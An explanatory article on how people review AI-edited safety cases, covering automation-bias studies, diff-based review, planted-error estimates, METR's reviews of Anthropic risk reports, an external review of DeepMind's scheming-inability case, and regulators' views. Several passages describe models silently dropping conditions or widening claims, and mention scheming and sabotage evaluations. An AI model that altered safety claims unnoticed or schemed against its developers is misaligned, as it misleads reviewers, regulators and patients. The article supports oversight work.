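An engineer who writes "1,196 of 1,200 trials" has to open TR-14 to find the figures, but a reviewer who is shown them can approve them without opening it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information".

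The background section of *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as a reviewer would by approving the citation of TR-15. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the machine didn't point out, such as the deleted sentence about fat emulsions. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, missing content may be especially hard to notice because the reader has to recognise what isn't there.

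Fluent writing probably makes both errors more likely, though the evidence is thin. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) states that fluent explanations make a model's output seem more credible, but doesn't test this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls a similar idea plausible, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly. Safety cases give another reason to expect this effect. Awkward sentences make a reviewer stop and reread, and some are awkward because their author had to fit in a condition. When a model smooths out such a sentence, it removes both the condition and the awkwardness that would have made the reviewer reread it.

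Whole-text rewrites also make changes in meaning harder to find, because comparison software marks every sentence that differs from the old version. If a patch edit changes 4 sentences in a chapter of 300, the reviewer has 4 marks to check. A rewrite might reword 280 of them, and the change from "limits" to "prevents" would then be one mark among 280. Many reviewers would give up on the comparison and read only the new chapter, where they couldn't see that a condition had been lost.

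### What happens when people review output with errors

The study most like document review tested primary care physicians on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the 2025 paper by Biro and colleagues. Epocrates reports that they submitted 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

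Together, these figures imply that in between a fifth and a third of cases, the physician edited a faulty draft but left the error in. A manager who sees that a reviewer has made many edits to a chapter therefore can't assume that the reviewer checked its facts.

The study seems to have had only about 20 participants, since Epocrates mentions 13 to 15 who didn't deal adequately with the errors. The task also differs from reviewing an edit, because the physicians had no approved version to compare the draft with. Safety engineers have one, which should help them, but they must review hundreds of pages instead of a short message.

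Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

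A company might accidentally reproduce this design. If the first ten edited chapters a reviewer checks have no errors, the reviewer will trust the eleventh more. But rating an image is a single judgment with no test report to check it against, and an editing model that got 30% of its changes wrong would probably lose the reviewer's trust quickly.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than those made without it, while correct advice helped a great deal. The review also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. Claims in safety cases can be hard to verify because a reviewer may have to find a report, understand the test and decide how far the result applies.

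Other studies found much lower rates of error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7%, they changed a correct judgment to a wrong one. The 560 include every case where the AI was right or agreed with them, so the 7% doesn't measure how often they accepted bad advice. The experts switched their answer only 67 times, and 57% of those switches were from right to wrong.

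*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. The cadets switched to an AI's incorrect answer at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. A safety case reviewer can make the same mistake by rejecting a correction to a figure because a model proposed it.

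These studies can't give a detection rate for safety cases because their results vary too much and none of the tasks involved tracing an edited claim to its evidence. The differences between them are more useful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that didn't. All four negative studies used experts doing tasks from their own field, and the positive studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker effects. Many of the rest used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. This is mildly encouraging for safety engineers, who have a reason to care, although the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study were also working on a familiar task.

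### Effort, time and deciding first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI-generated if correcting them took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. An approval screen that accepts an edit with one button but requires a form to reject it would therefore be a poor design.

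In the tumour study, the experts' estimates were less accurate under time pressure, although they gave up correct judgments at about the same rate as when they weren't hurried. A company that tracked only the number of mistakes would therefore miss the harm done by deadlines.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which is more specific than simply warning them that the model makes mistakes. It adds that early experiences with a system strongly shape later behaviour. A new reviewer could start by working through a chapter with known errors and then check which ones they missed.

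*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw the machine's answer reduced over-reliance. It also cites evidence that AI explanations can increase over-reliance, except where they make the output easy to verify. So a model that adds "I clarified the wording" to each patch may only reassure the reviewer, whereas a link to the right page of TR-14 would let them check the patch without searching for the source.

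Showing both sides of an argument is less promising. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw a model's answer and shifted their own answers towards it. Giving them the model's arguments for both possible answers didn't improve accuracy overall. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did help when the model was wrong, but a new experiment would be needed to confirm that.

### A review that answers these causes

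A reviewer should compare the draft with the last approved version, using a separate list of deletions. The removal of the saline sentence then appears as an item to approve, so the reviewer doesn't have to notice that the sentence is missing.

For every changed claim, the reviewer opens the cited evidence. Claims about test results need a stricter check, in which the reviewer writes down what the evidence supports before reading the edited sentence. In the firmware example, the reviewer would read TR-14, write "firmware 2.3, saline, bench, 4 misses", and then find firmware 2.4 in the edited sentence. This method is too slow for every sentence in a long document, but in most chapters few sentences report tests.

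Changes of meaning should go to the claim's owner, the engineer responsible for that part of the system. Someone who ran the trials is more likely to know why a sentence contains an odd restriction. *For the record* supports this indirectly. It reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is far better than the physicians did with AI-drafted messages, probably because people remember what they dictated, though speech recognition also tends to produce obvious errors.

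The owner of a claim may want it to sound strong, so someone else should check the evidence. That reviewer shouldn't have written the instruction to the model or accepted the patches. UK nuclear engineers use a similar division when they justify complex equipment. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases*, describes a justification with two "legs". One shows that the manufacturer followed good practice, and the other consists of checks by people independent of the manufacturer. A technique can count toward only one leg. Under the same rule, if the editing team used an entailment check to clean up its draft, that check couldn't also count as the independent review.

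A manufacturer can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by adding known errors to a copy of the draft. Suppose it adds 20, and the reviewer finds 14 of them along with 7 real ones. The detection rate is 70%, so the draft probably contained about 7 / 0.7 = 10 real errors, and about 3 remain. Because 20 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%, which corresponds to about 1 to 8 remaining errors.

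The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. An invented report number is easier to spot than a missing "adult", so the planted errors should include deletions, small changes in certainty and the wrong firmware version. They must stay in the copy, so someone has to keep a list of them and transfer only the reviewer's corrections to the real draft.

Approval should apply to one exact version of the safety argument. Software can store a hash of the file with the signature. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. If an engineer has the model make a small edit after approval, the hash no longer matches and the approval lapses.

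The company should also keep a record of each change the model made. Here is an invented entry for the pump:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Compared with | Approved version 12 |
| Draft | Version 13, with its hash |
| Model and instruction | Model name and version, and the full text of the request |
| Old words | "limits air infusion in adult use" |
| New words | "limits air infusion in adults and adolescents" |
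| Evidence opened | TR-14, a bench test, and the report that sets the adult air limit |
| Decision | Refused by the owner, because nobody has set a limit for adolescents |

If someone later discovers that a model tends to widen the scope of claims, the company can use these records to find every chapter the model edited.

### What the checking costs

Reviewing a model's draft can take up the time that the model saved in writing it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians had to edit almost all of the drafts, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts had reduced their workload. A company's engineers may likewise report that a model saves them time even if measurements don't consistently show it.

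Dartmouth researchers reported in July 2026 that editing AI-drafted patient portal messages can take longer than writing them from scratch. They tested Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. The drafts often introduced errors and unnecessary details, and failed to ask relevant follow-up questions. The article lists the dataset as 146,000 messages, but Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) lists it as more than 146,000 conversations, which could be much more text.

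Replies to patients are new documents, so these results may be too pessimistic for light edits. The number of changed sentences probably matters most. Suppose that an update to a 300-sentence chapter takes 10 hours by hand, that a model halves the drafting time, and that checking each changed sentence against its evidence takes 6 minutes:

| Method | Drafting | Sentences changed | Checking | Total |
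|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 hours | 30 | 3 hours | 13 hours |
| Model, patch edit | 5 hours | 30 | 3 hours | 8 hours |
| Model, whole-text rewrite | 5 hours | 280 | 28 hours | 33 hours |

With these invented figures, the model saves time overall if it changes fewer than 80 sentences. The rewrite seems as quick as the patch edit only if nobody checks the changes.

### METR and the sixteenth answer

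METR's work on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what a reviewer can find by tracing one sentence to its evidence. The report rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low". Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model, with modest improvements to its scaffolding (the software and tools around it), could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

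Anthropic summarised the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But five of the 16 had initially given a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the summary treats the missing answer as a "no".

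METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. The survey could not show how far below 50% their estimates were, because "below 50%" was the lowest option on the form. Fifteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would all have chosen it. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%".

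METR also found that the risk report left out the word "modest" when describing a survey question about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. This slightly overstated the result, because the employees had not ruled out larger improvements. METR doesn't attribute either error to a language model, and people often write sentences like these.

Outsiders could see part of this because Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 had disclosed the five initial answers. METR learned about the missing one only through private correspondence.

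METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in the risk report inadequate. It based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research. A company could easily take such agreement as a reason to leave its argument unchanged, but similar outside evidence might not support the same conclusion for the next model.

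METR also specified which version of a report its findings applied to. It wrote one review of the risk report as it stood on April 27 and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR (2026) had done the same for Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, reviewing the versions of February 11 and March 3. There too it accepted the overall conclusion but called several supporting claims weak without more analysis.

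The research and development review took just over seven weeks, from March 6 to April 27. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. METR wants future arrangements to allow redactions but not vetoes. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

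Outside reviewers can also question the argument as a whole, which comparing two versions doesn't do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's public argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of them.

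Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, about four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns, so that they wouldn't simply adopt each other's views. Two of them then took one branch of the argument each, listed every defeater they could find and criticised each other's work. The team recommends that reviewers judge the remaining risk and the weakest parts of a case before reading what the developer thinks about them. Reading TR-14 before the edited claim applies the same idea.

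The reviewers found that DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also looked for counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, but someone had access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed.

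In one clear example of broken support, DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for its claim that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph with an intuitive analogy. An automated check that every claim has evidence beneath it would have passed this claim.

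DeepMind might reasonably object to the reviewers judging the case as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, since they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or published it as exploratory research. They also had little contact with the company, so it may have answers to some of their questions. Barrett and colleagues praise the case as unusually explicit and attribute its gaps to the state of the field.

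An external review this thorough can't be repeated after every edit. If a company published a report every three months, a team working at this pace would finish about when the next one appeared. External reviewers seem best suited to checking the approved version that later edits start from, while the company's own reviewers check the changes in between. METR has also tried writing the assessment itself, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

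### Corrections after release

Some errors survive every review, so a document needs a way to correct them in public. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is more than 240 pages long, on April 7, 2026, and added a changelog the next day. Anthropic removed the quotation from the wrong model, updated Eleos AI Research's findings, fixed two typos in model names, and renamed a capability index. The card had used the same name for Anthropic's internal version of the index and the public leaderboard, so readers might have compared scores from two different scales.

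The June correction changed an alignment rating from "low" to "very low" because the original rating had overstated the risk as Anthropic judged it. An error that understated the risk would have been more dangerous and just as easy to make.

These changelogs give the date and generally the section, so a reader can find the affected passage. They don't record how anybody found the errors or whether other documents had already repeated them. A safety case should go further, because other people may have based decisions on the faulty sentence. If the pump's manufacturer discovers that "firmware 2.4" should have been "2.3", it has to correct the file, tell the hospitals and regulators that received the approved version, and then decide whether the claim still holds.

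### Who answers for an AI-written safety document

The clearest regulatory statement comes from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026) states that a company using AI this way must review the documents for accuracy and compliance with the rules, and that Purolea's failure to do so was itself a violation. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this work.

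The inspectors also found that Purolea had never validated its manufacturing process before distributing its drugs. The company replied that it didn't know validation was required because the requirement had never appeared in the AI agent's output. FDA did not accept this error of omission as an excuse.

This was an extreme case. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes, so the letter doesn't show how FDA would treat a careful manufacturer that missed one altered word. The letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

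The UK government's *10th CNS UK national report* states that companies holding nuclear site licences have primary responsibility for safety under UK law. The Office for Nuclear Regulation takes the same approach to AI systems and expects the company to explain how any regulated system operates safely. Neither source is about AI-written text, but a company responsible for a reactor's safety is presumably also responsible for the written argument that the reactor is safe.

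More specific nuclear guidance may be coming. Salisbury CND's *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025), a campaign group's repost of a trade-press item, reports that ONR was considering "AI-enhanced drafting" of safety assessments as part of a review of its assessment principles. A Nuclear Institute strategy document lists guidance on using generative AI to support safety cases as an action for the sector. In May, ONR (2026) published findings from a project with ten organisations on AI in nuclear regulation, and stressed that they don't represent a formal regulatory position.

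ONR is also experimenting with language models. Innovation News Network's *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* describes a trial in which the models help inspectors find key information in safety cases, while the inspectors still make the decisions. If the author and the regulator both rely partly on models to read a safety case, both could miss a changed condition, so it becomes more important that a person has checked the test report.

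Auditors face a similar question. Compliance Week reports that the UK's audit regulator has told firms they can't blame the technology when something goes wrong.

The drug rules that FDA cited against Purolea don't govern infusion pumps, which are medical devices. A pump manufacturer has to check the rules for devices, just as an aircraft maker has to check with its aviation authority. Unless the applicable rules assign responsibility differently, the people who sign a safety case should assume they are responsible for all of it, including any sentence the model changed without their knowledge.
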